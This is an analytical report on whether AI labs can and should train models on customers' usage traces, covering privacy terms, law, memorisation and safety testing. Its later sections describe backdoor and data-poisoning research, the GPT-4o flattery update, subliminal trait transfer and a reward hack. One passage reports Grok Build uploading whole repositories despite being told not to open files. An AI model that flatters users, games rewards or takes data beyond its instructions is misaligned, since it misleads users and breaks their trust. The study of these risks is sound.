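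Corrections go out of date as models improve. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the share of agents' code that users didn't keep fell by about a quarter in five months, though better models may explain only part of that. Grok's newest pre-training data took about as long to reach customers, so a lab that pre-trains on corrections should expect a fair number of them to concern mistakes its models no longer make. Users' requests go out of date more slowly, because people will still want agents to repair their sales reports after the agents have learned to do it correctly.

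## Which traces a lab may use

A lab's right to train on a customer's session depends on the product, the type of account and often a single setting.

### What the terms allow

Most AI companies train on data from personal accounts unless the user objects, and leave out data from business accounts unless the customer agrees. GitHub adopted this arrangement for its coding assistant, Copilot, on 24 April 2026, a month after announcing it in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). Under Anthropic's *Data policies*, individuals choose whether the company trains on their data, and the company excludes commercial customers' data unless they opt in.

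Cursor's rule depends on a setting called Privacy Mode, according to its terms of 3 September 2026, stored by ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies. Those terms predate Cursor's new name, Grok Build, which *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 30 November. The entry below for personal Grok accounts relies mainly on a secondary summary, *Does Grok train on your data?* by BAA Atlas. The entries for OpenAI and Google give the companies' 2025 terms.

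| Product | Date of terms | Trains by default? | How to change it | How long the company keeps sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans | 2025 | Yes | Opt out in settings or use a temporary chat | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API and business plans | 2025 | No | Opt in | API: up to 30 days, or zero for approved customers |
| Claude, personal plans | October 2025 | User chooses at sign-up | Settings | Up to 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
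| Claude, API and commercial plans | November 2026 | No | Opt in | At least 30 days for Fable and Mythos models, with a temporary exemption for some customers |
| Gemini app, personal accounts | 2025 | Yes | Turn off activity history | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for chats that reviewers read |
| Gemini API | 2025 | Free: yes, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Paid: no | Pay for the service | 55 days for abuse checks |
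| Gemini in Google Workspace | 2025 | No | Customer gives permission | Administrator decides |
| Grok, personal accounts | June 2026 | Yes | Opt out in settings or use Private Chat | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Cursor, now Grok Build | September 2026 | Only with Privacy Mode off | Privacy Mode | With Privacy Mode on, model providers keep only sessions that abuse detectors flag |
| GitHub Copilot | April 2026 | Free, Pro and Pro+: yes. Business and Enterprise: no | Opt out in settings | No period announced |

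Rating an answer can override these choices. Under their 2025 terms, OpenAI and Anthropic could train on a whole conversation if the user rated an answer in it, even if that user had turned training off. At Anthropic this applied to commercial customers too. GitHub also collects ratings, but excludes users who have opted out. People rate few answers, so this exception probably adds little data, but an employee can make a conversation available for training with one click, without asking the employer.

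Whether a lab may train on API traffic can depend on whether the developer pays. Google may train on what developers send through the free Gemini API, but not the paid one, and it warns free users not to submit anything confidential. A start-up might therefore contribute data from its early experiments but stop when it starts paying, around the time it gets real customers.

### Are business traces really out of reach?

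The most specialised sessions tend to come from companies, because companies employ the lawyers, engineers and analysts who do specialised work. Default exclusions can therefore change the training data drastically. Suppose business accounts produce 80 of every 100 sessions and 2% of them opt in, while 70% of personal accounts allow training. The lab may then use

80 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.70 = 15.6 sessions

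and only 1.6 of these, about 10%, come from businesses. These rates are invented, since no lab publishes its own, but any low opt-in rate has a similar effect.

The terms at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub largely confirm the exclusion. Cursor is the important exception, because its rule depends on Privacy Mode rather than the type of account. When the setting is off, Cursor may train on code, prompts and editor actions. A company that had never turned Privacy Mode on could have contributed the kind of specialised session that other labs exclude. Administrators on enterprise plans can enforce the setting for everyone, but smaller firms may have to leave it to each programmer. Cursor's rule may help explain how it could supply trillions of tokens for Grok 4.5, though it hasn't published how many came from companies.

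Cursor's terms are somewhat ambiguous about whose models the data may train. The September terms let Cursor "train our models" on data from users who leave Privacy Mode off. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI before SpaceX completed the acquisition. If the earlier terms used the same words, Cursor had permission to train Grok 4.5 on this data only if a joint model counted as Cursor's own.

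Company work also enters training through employees' personal accounts. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars programmers from using personal Copilot plans on university code unless they turn training off and get written approval. GitHub itself excludes repositories that belong to enterprises. It doesn't train on other private repositories "at rest", but it may train on the parts that Copilot processes while someone is working. If the shop's programmer kept the sales report in a personal repository and used a Pro plan with the default settings, GitHub could train on the session.

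A lab can also use traces from a business it controls. GitHub began by training on the sessions of Microsoft's employees, and says this increased acceptance rates in several programming languages. It gives no figures, and acceptance is a weak measure of quality, but the claim at least concerns real sessions at a large company. Microsoft has many kinds of engineers but few hospitals or factories, which have the records that are hardest to imitate.

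### What remains when the names are gone

Companies often answer objections to training by promising to remove names. In *Customer data for AI use*, the lawyer Evan Brown (2026) explains why this may not satisfy a business. Brown imagines a manufacturer that gives an AI vendor twenty years of equipment-failure records, quality reports and troubleshooting guides. The vendor deletes serial numbers and the names of employees and customers, but a model can still learn that a certain combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history predicts a failure three weeks ahead.

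A competitor would learn little from the date of one machine's breakdown but a lot from that rule. Brown adds that the value may lie in how a company sorts its records. Its categories of failure, cause and remedy can reflect years of experience, even if no single document explains them. Combining many records can protect individuals better, but it may also expose more of the company's methods by making such patterns easier to find.

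Brown calls the result a knowledge leak. The vendor improves a shared model, which then helps other manufacturers recognise the same problems, although they never see the original records. A contract that gives the customer ownership of its data and requires the vendor to delete it when the contract ends doesn't prevent this, because deleting the records doesn't change the model's weights. He suggests that customers negotiate what a system may learn and whether what it learns must stay with them.

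He describes a risk but gives no case in which a competitor obtained a method this way. One session will rarely teach a model anything distinctive, but a manufacturer's staff could repeat the same method in thousands of sessions, and a lab that selects unusual, successful work would favour those sessions.

The problem extends beyond traces. Brown discusses Google's proposed purchase of Spirit Airlines' de-identified business data, which reportedly includes years of internal communications and operational records. Google has said the data could be useful for training models. A lab that buys such an archive needs no permission from the airline's competitors, though the correspondence may also describe some of their methods.

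### Legal limits

Under privacy law, a business customer's permission may not be enough for a lab to train on its traces. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to follow that customer's instructions. A lab that trains its own model on the data is using it for its own purpose, so it needs its own legal ground. The customer also needs a legal ground for passing the data on. The online shop could agree to training on its code, but its test data might contain orders from buyers who have never dealt with the lab.

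The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that a lab's legitimate interests can justify training on personal data. The training must be necessary for a lawful purpose, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the lab's interest. The board also said that a trained model is not always anonymous, because someone may be able to extract personal data from it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X to court in 2024, and X agreed never to train Grok on the personal data in EU users' public posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August that year.

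Trade-secret law protects methods as well as names. The EU's 2016 directive covers information that is secret and has commercial value because it is secret, if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act has similar conditions. A company that lets a vendor train a shared model on a secret method may therefore find it harder to show that it took reasonable steps. Both laws allow competitors to discover a method independently, and neither mentions methods that competitors obtain through a model's weights.

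Contracts add two limits. The first is on changing the terms after collecting the data. The US Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that a company could break the law by quietly rewriting its terms to allow AI training on data it already held. Its remedies can extend beyond stored data to the model itself. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete algorithms developed from users' photos. A lab that had mixed improper traces into a base model would find such an order extremely expensive.

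A lab may also need permission from another lab. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to develop competing models. A session in Cursor could contain a request from the customer, code from the customer's employer and a fix written by a rival lab's model, so the customer's consent would cover only part of the trace. A lab could discard the fix and keep the request and the customer's correction of the fix, but the correction would be much harder to understand.

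In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August 2026, OpenAI proposed to cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, and referred to earlier breaches by Elon Musk's companies. This is a competitor's account, and a prediction about SpaceX's future conduct is not evidence that Cursor had trained on OpenAI's output.

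### The dispute over 30-day retention

The largest customer dispute of 2026 began with Anthropic's rule that, from 9 June, prompts and outputs for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had to be kept for 30 days, even for organisations with zero-data-retention agreements. In *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic explained that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt or spread a data-extortion campaign over many sessions. A filter that checks one request at a time and then discards it can miss both.

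The rule was meant to detect misuse, and Anthropic's standard terms still excluded commercial data from training. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), Anthropic denied that it had wanted the data for training and said that it had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. Outsiders can't check that statement directly, but the design of the rule supports it. Data that a lab normally deletes after 30 days is poorly suited to training a base model, because the traces may have to wait months for a training run.

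Many businesses still declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, refused to run its verified tests because it didn't want to expose its private test questions. These customers had reasons to object even if their data was never used for training, because an intruder can steal stored data and a court can demand it. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI said customers with zero retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data.

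They also had to trust Anthropic to define the exceptions. In June, Anthropic said it would keep data beyond 30 days if the data was part of a safety investigation or if the law required it. The later version, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, refers instead to data that automated safety systems have flagged. An automated flag seems easier to trigger than an investigation, and Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years.

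On 1 September, Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. Companies can keep the records in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Automated systems scan the records for misuse and send any alerts to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read the records. Shortly before, OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, and reaffirmed zero retention for approved business customers. The Stack also noted the similarity.

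The replacement entered public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that Anthropic won't use the information to train its models or its misuse classifiers. The default rule still applies to other customers, although Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers eligible organisations temporary zero retention for their internal applications. The dispute therefore changed where some customers' data are stored and who can read them, but it neither added nor removed a source of training data for Anthropic.

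Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* summarised a September report by The Information that several companies were limiting which models their employees could use and for which tasks. The companies feared that the labs would train on their intellectual property, but the report does not document any lab doing so.

OpenAI and Anthropic both collect metadata about how business customers use their products. OpenAI says it uses the metadata to understand usage, and Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises its metadata and doesn't train on it. Neither explains in much detail what it collects. The metadata could reveal a customer's project if it included file names or task descriptions, but counts of requests would reveal little.

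### SpaceXAI and the limits of a setting

The original Grok Build gave customers a more concrete reason for distrust by uploading their projects, until SpaceXAI stopped the uploads in July. CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026) reports that when a researcher known as Cereblab told the agent to reply only "OK" and not to open any files, it still uploaded the whole project with its version history, which included passwords that programmers had deleted months earlier. In a test on a 12-gigabyte project, the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, although the coding task needed 192 kilobytes.

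Grok Build uploaded users' complete code repositories even when they turned off the setting that allowed SpaceXAI to improve its models with their data, according to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026). The privacy command that SpaceXAI recommended controlled only how long the company kept the data. A switch on SpaceXAI's servers stopped the uploads for all users. When SpaceXAI published the program's code, it still contained the disabled upload functions.

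Musk promised to delete the uploads and asked users to keep sharing some data to help with debugging. Nobody outside the company can confirm the deletion. Axios reported that it was also unclear how many customers the uploads affected, how long SpaceXAI stored the files, and whether anyone opened them. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, had seen no official explanation of why the files were uploaded. The tests showed that turning off training didn't stop the collection, but they couldn't show whether SpaceXAI trained on any of the data.

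In October, The Information reported in *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* that Cursor's engineers had discovered a potential problem while developing Grok Bot, a personal AI agent that SpaceXAI introduced in August. SpaceX was still buying Cursor at the time. The investigation suggests that staff thought confidential data could have reached SpaceX, but it doesn't establish that any did or that a model learned from it.

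The merger has made it harder to know which rules apply. In the Cursor forum thread *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, yu-iskw asked about Grok Bot and was told that customers who sign in through Cursor keep Cursor's privacy settings, whatever SpaceXAI's general policy allows. Cursor promises zero-retention agreements with all providers in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, but its enterprise page lists some models that those agreements don't cover and that need an administrator's approval.

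### Ways to widen access

The simplest way to get business traces is to ask customers for them. Anthropic's Development Partner Program lets commercial customers opt in, and labs can offer discounts or payment in return. Opt-in programmes give the clearest permission, but the companies with the most valuable methods risk the most by joining. A lab could make joining easier by accepting narrower permission. For instance, a manufacturer might share sessions in which an agent misused a common programming tool, but not those about its equipment.

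Another option is federated learning, which moves the training to the data. Google has done this for years with the small language models in its Gboard keyboard. Each phone trains on its user's typing, which stays on the phone, and sends back a change to the weights. Google then combines the changes from many phones. This is much harder with a frontier model. A model with 1.5 trillion weights takes up 3 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, and its developer wouldn't want to give every customer a copy. Training a small set of extra weights would shrink each update, but the customer's system would still need access to the main model.

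Derived data may be a more practical compromise. A lab's software could run in the customer's cloud, find sessions in which the agent failed, and write practice tasks that the customer inspects before releasing them. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards already monitors misuse in a similar way, with alerts that contain no prompts or responses. But the software would have to read everything, as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out about the labs' monitoring systems. A reviewer could also miss a trade secret in a harmless-looking task.

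Federated learning doesn't by itself prevent a model from remembering what it trained on. Differential privacy limits this mathematically. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and for any set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means that training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without the record, and δ is a tiny allowance for failures of this guarantee. At ε = 2, including a record can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from that allowance.

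The usual method limits the length of each record's gradient to some maximum C and adds random noise to the sum. For a batch of B records and a model with d weights, the noise in the average gradient has a length of about

σC√d ÷ B

where σ sets the amount of noise. With σ = 1, a billion weights and a batch of 1,000, the noise is about 32 times as long as the largest possible average gradient. A batch of 500,000 reduces it to 6% of that maximum. Noise also cancels partly over many steps, so private training can work, but it needs very large batches and a great deal of computing.

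Google pre-trained VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights released in September 2025, with ε = 2, and found it about as useful as models trained without such a guarantee roughly five years earlier. The guarantee covers single sequences of 1,024 tokens. A 20,000-token trace would fill about 20 of them, which raises ε for the whole trace to about 40. The permitted factor is then e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, so almost nothing is guaranteed for a whole session, although the real leak may be much smaller than this bound.

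A lab could reduce the performance loss from differential privacy by pre-training normally on public text and applying the protection only to later training on traces. Xuechen Li and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) that larger pre-trained models did better in private fine-tuning. However, their tasks used texts far shorter than a working session.

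To protect a trade secret, the lab would have to count all of a company's sessions as one record, because the secret may appear in thousands of them. The model could then learn only what many companies' sessions have in common. It might learn that an average over an empty set is undefined, since programmers everywhere make that correction, but it could learn almost nothing about a failure pattern that only one manufacturer has discovered. This would give the manufacturer the protection it wants, but the lab would gain less from the manufacturer's traces.

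## Risks of training on a model's own use

A model trained on traces without a guarantee like differential privacy may repeat parts of customers' sessions to other people. Traces can also teach a model things the lab never intended, because strangers write some of the text and an older model writes much of the rest.

### Repeating customers' text

A model in training can predict a random password only by copying it from the context or remembering it. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, measured how much text models remember after a single pass through the data. They fine-tuned small models on a million passages of 128 tokens, then gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 50. They excluded passages the model could already complete before fine-tuning. A model with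 1.4 billion weights reproduced 4.1% of the passages from real conversations in WildChat and 2.6% of those from public code, but only 0.015% of those from ordinary web pages.

Much of the memorised WildChat text was probably not secret. The eight-token sequences in a memorised passage typically occurred thousands of times elsewhere in the data, compared with about a hundred times for similar passages that the model hadn't memorised. Users paste the same templates into many conversations, and the model learns them. A customer's password is therefore at greater risk in a settings file that the agent opens every day than in a single message.

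Larger models memorise more. Across five Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, the memorised share of chats grew roughly as

share ∝ N^0.39

where N is the number of weights, so a model ten times as large memorised about 2.5 times as much. The exponent for code was similar, at 0.43. But the estimate for chats has a confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.63, which is too wide to predict the rate for a model of Grok's size, about a hundred times larger than any that Borkar and colleagues tested.

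Repetition matters much less when the model can copy the secret. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' requests and to state a four-digit code for each customer. They later hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by how likely the model thought each one was. If the true code has rank r, its exposure is

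log₂ 10,000 − log₂ r

which is 13.3 when the true code comes first. When the customer's message had left out the code during training, the median exposure reached 13.3 within 16 repetitions. When the message had included the code, it was still below 1.2 after 64 repetitions. That corresponds to about 4,350th place or worse, which is close to chance.

The result suggests another reason to mask customers' files. Suppose an agent reads a password in a file and repeats it in a command. If the lab keeps the file as context and trains only on the command, the model mainly learns to copy the password from the file. If a privacy filter removes the password from the file but misses it in the command, the model has nothing to copy and has to memorize the password, so a careless filter could be worse for that password than no filter.

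How well a model memorises text also depends on when in training the text appears. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted book passages, artificial biographies and chats into the pre-training data of models with 1 and 8 billion weights, repeating some of them up to 256 times. With the same number of copies, models memorised the insertions less well in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Models given the insertions only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, while models given them only in the last quarter memorised more than models given them throughout. Mid-training comes late and uses less text, so it is a risky place for traces. But Schwarzschild and colleagues found that models memorised late text least when the size of the training steps shrank towards the end of the run, so a lab can partly offset the risk by reducing step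 size in this way.

Rewriting traces doesn't reliably stop a model from memorising the personal details in them. Wei and colleagues compared training on exact copies of biographies with training on many paraphrases of each one. Their larger model was better at recalling personal details from a name alone after training on the paraphrases, at least when there were many repetitions. A lab therefore has to remove such details before it rewrites a trace.

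A lab can also remove the passages that a model is most likely to memorise. Borkar and colleagues built a classifier that identifies these passages before training begins. Dropping the riskiest tenth of the data cut memorisation from 3.7% to 1.9% for code and from 4.9% to 2.9% for chats, with little effect on the model's quality. A lab could make the predictions with a small model, since the largest Qwen model memorised nearly everything that the smallest did. But the largest also memorised many passages that the smallest didn't, and a small model is worse at predicting those, especially in chats.

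### Strangers in the training data

Anyone with an account can write part of a trace, including people who want to tamper with the next model. Patel asks, without answering, how labs that combine lessons from many users would stop malicious users from planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger training runs safer. The team pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean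 text as the smallest. In the largest, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

If Cursor's "trillions" of tokens came from 100 million sessions, 250 poisoned sessions would be one in 400,000. A lab evidently can't rely on the other sessions to dilute the effect of a few bad ones. But the backdoor in the main experiment only made models produce gibberish, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would survive post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

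Poisoned traces would also have to get through the lab's filters, and masking users' text stops the model from learning to write it. But the lab most wants to learn from users' corrections, which are also what an attacker can most easily control. The lab could wait to train on a correction until several unrelated customers had made it. This would stop a single dishonest user, though not a large group of false accounts, and the lab would lose some useful corrections that few customers make.

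Checking customers' data separately may not be enough. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In a harmless test, a model trained only on the poisoned examples never answered in German. After training on the same examples mixed with 20 times as many clean ones, it answered in German 72% of the time when a cue was present. Clarke and colleagues think the clean examples provide a contrast that helps the model connect the behaviour with the cue. In another experiment, adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers when the cue was present from 6.7% to 15.7%.

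A lab might therefore test a batch of sessions, find nothing wrong and still create a backdoor by adding the batch to its ordinary data. To find the backdoor, it would have to test a model trained on the whole mixture. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only two small language models, so it isn't clear whether the effect occurs in pre-training or in much larger models. They suggest that labs remove templates and other features that identify where data came from before they mix sources, but they haven't tested this defence.

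### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

Users can also make a model worse unintentionally by rewarding answers they enjoy. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

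OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score it 0.3 lower. With weights of 80% and 20%, the honest answer leads by

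0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.10

With equal weights, its lead becomes

0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05

so training now favours the flattering answer, although neither reward has changed.

OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem, but the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. So the episode doesn't show how much damage ratings would do on their own.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. The trial was a weak check because it partly measured thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward also used. A lab needs at least some measures that it doesn't train on, such as the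 share of edits, whose fall led Cursor to notice one of Composer's reward hacks.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good, take testers' impressions more seriously, and announce even subtle updates.

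A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reward flattery less, but it also slows the training cycle because long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure.

A similar mistake in a base model would be harder to correct. If a lab chose highly rated traces for mid-training, the new model could learn flattery by imitating them. Going back to the previous base model would mean giving up months of other improvements.

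### Faults that pass to the next model

A lab can search old traces for visible faults, such as insecure code or the zero in the sales report, but not for faults that leave no visible sign in the text. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that models can pass on traits through apparently unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student may then start to name cats as its favourite animal.

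Cloud's team found this effect only when the teacher and student started from the same model. A simplified version of their argument explains why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A training step of size η that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and Δ is

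Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the text contains only numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the argument no longer applies.

Grok 4.6 met this condition because it shared a base with Grok 4.5, which generated some of its training sessions. Grok 4.7 had a new base, so it did not. If subliminal learning does require a shared starting model, changing the base would prevent it.

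*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this view. In its experiments, a liking for cats, dogs or tigers didn't pass between the OLMo and Qwen model families in either direction. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find some transfer between different models. They fine-tuned thousands of small students on teachers' numbers and counted those that ended up with a stronger preference than any of the control students:

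| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Using a new base model therefore seems to greatly reduce the risk, but not eliminate it. The practical risk may be even smaller, because many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after so much training that the student models' general language ability had declined.

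Distillation from the teacher's probabilities is riskier. When Tang and colleagues trained students this way, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This happened partly because the teacher gave animal names a higher probability, even though they didn't appear in the text. After the researchers removed those names from the training signal, almost none of the preference passed from one Pythia model to a larger one. Stored traces carry less of this information than the teacher probabilities NVIDIA used for distillation.

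Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile side effect of low-rank adaptation. In their experiments it disappeared with full fine-tuning, and it often disappeared when the student's standing instructions changed. Tang and colleagues have since produced it with full fine-tuning in a small model, so low-rank adaptation isn't necessary. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral.

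A new model can pick up traits from an old model's outputs, but this is hard to predict, and most of the evidence concerns harmless preferences in small models. Clarke and colleagues did pass on misaligned behaviour through lists of numbers, so the risk should be taken seriously. If a lab knows its old model has a fault, it should test the new one for that fault directly, even if the traces look clean.

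### Tests that go out of date

Training stores safety behaviour in the same weights as everything else, so any update can change it and make earlier safety tests less reliable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of security professionals who object when a model refuses to help them. Most of them have a legitimate reason, so a model that learns from users' satisfaction gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it.

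Small changes can add up unnoticed. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the difference between consecutive versions as

D = P(gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x))

where gₜ(x) is what version t does with request x, such as answering or refusing. Suppose a lab accepts any update for which D is at most 0.1%. At one update every five hours, 30 days of updates could change as many as

144 × 0.1% = 14.4%

of outcomes without a single update failing the test. The lab should therefore also compare each version with the last one that it tested fully.

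*RADE* recommends using a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. The fresh set is especially important for models trained on traces, because test material can get into the training data, as Cursor's own code did. The measure misses harmful changes in an answer's content, so a lab also needs other tests.

Some apparent changes in a model are only noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that models vary their answers and that the AI judges scoring them make mistakes. Researchers have to compare a model with itself to measure how much the results vary without an update. Detecting a small change takes many samples, which is difficult in a five-hour cycle.

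Monthly or quarterly inspections, which Patel prefers to checks before release, can leave customers exposed to a dangerous change for weeks. If the change arrived at a random time, quarterly inspections that never missed anything would still take 45 days on average to find it. GPT-4o's flattering update was in use for only about five days, so a quarterly inspection would probably have missed it. A check before release can protect customers from the start, but the GPT-4o update passed such a check because OpenAI wasn't testing for flattery.

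Inspectors could examine the records of many updates for a trend, which a single release test can't reveal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests detailed logs of what a model learned, limits on drift that trigger a new evaluation, and continuous certification, though it considers none of these fully developed. A reasonable combination would be full tests for every new base model, automatic drift limits for small updates, and regular inspections of the logs.

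### Fast updates or a slow cycle

Frequent updates make a model more likely to flatter users and to drift in ways the lab hasn't tested, because the lab reacts quickly to users' approval and has little time to study each version. They also let an attacker find out sooner whether an attack has worked. But a lab can easily undo a small update, as OpenAI did within about a day.

Memorised secrets are a bigger problem when a lab rarely replaces its base model, because a password in the base model's weights can remain in every release built on it. If a lab keeps one base for 18 months, its releases also share a starting point, which makes subliminal learning strongest.

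It is unclear which arrangement makes poisoning worse. A slow cycle gives the lab more time to inspect the data and test the finished mixture, and later training on clean text may weaken a backdoor. But a backdoor that survived in the base model could affect every product built on it until the lab replaced that model.

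## Whether labs can capture the value

A lab could train on its customers' traces, end up with a better model and still earn no more than before. Its rivals might improve just as quickly, or its customers might want so much in return for their sessions that nothing is left. The argument that labs will profit has four premises, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. Traces make the next model better than it would otherwise have been.
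2. Rivals can't get equally good data.
3. The improvement earns more than the lab pays for permission and training.
4. Customers can't bargain the gain away.

### How much another session adds

The evidence that traces improve a model is stronger for post-training than for base-model training. Cursor measured small gains among real users after its reward updates, but nobody has published a comparison that isolates the effect of customers' traces on a base model. A lab's profit also depends more on whether having more traces gives it an advantage over competitors than on whether traces help at all.

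In *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright model competition between two firms that improve their products with customers' data. In their model, the leader's advantage depends partly on the shape of the learning curve. In an earlier article for *Harvard Business Review*, they compare smart thermostats with driver-assistance systems. A thermostat learns a household's habits within days, so a newcomer's product is soon about as good as the leader's. Driver assistance has to work even in rare situations, so it keeps improving with far more data.

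In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel expected each additional copy of an AI model to learn less from being used. He wrote that the first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal, and the next thousand less. He doubted that the millionth would notice anything important that the other 999,999 had missed.

An invented example shows what this depends on. Suppose a lab needs 100 examples of a correction before its model learns from it. With a million usable sessions, the lab can teach lessons that come up at least once in 10,000 sessions. A rival with ten million can also teach those that come up only once in 100,000. If there are 1,000 such extra lessons, each relevant to about one session in 30,000, together they affect

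1,000 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 3.3%

of sessions. If there are only 100, they affect about 0.3%, and few customers would notice the difference. Specialised work probably has more of these rare lessons than everyday chat, but most of it happens in business accounts, which labs exclude from training by default.

A lab that started collecting early has less of an advantage than it might seem, because traces go out of date. If their value halves every six months, a newcomer with the same traffic will have

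1 − 2^(−12/6) = 75%

of the established lab's useful stock after one year. A lab with more traffic keeps its advantage for as long as it keeps the traffic.

In his August 2026 essay, Patel predicted a growing advantage for the leading lab but didn't answer his earlier objection about the millionth copy. The two views are compatible if the best model attracts harder work as well as more of it. The lab might then still learn something from the millionth session, because nobody would have given that job to a weaker model.

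### What rivals can get elsewhere

A rival lab can teach its model the same things from different data. Many customers supply such data to several labs at once. Patel points out that a programmer can start a project in OpenAI's Codex and finish it in Anthropic's Claude Code.

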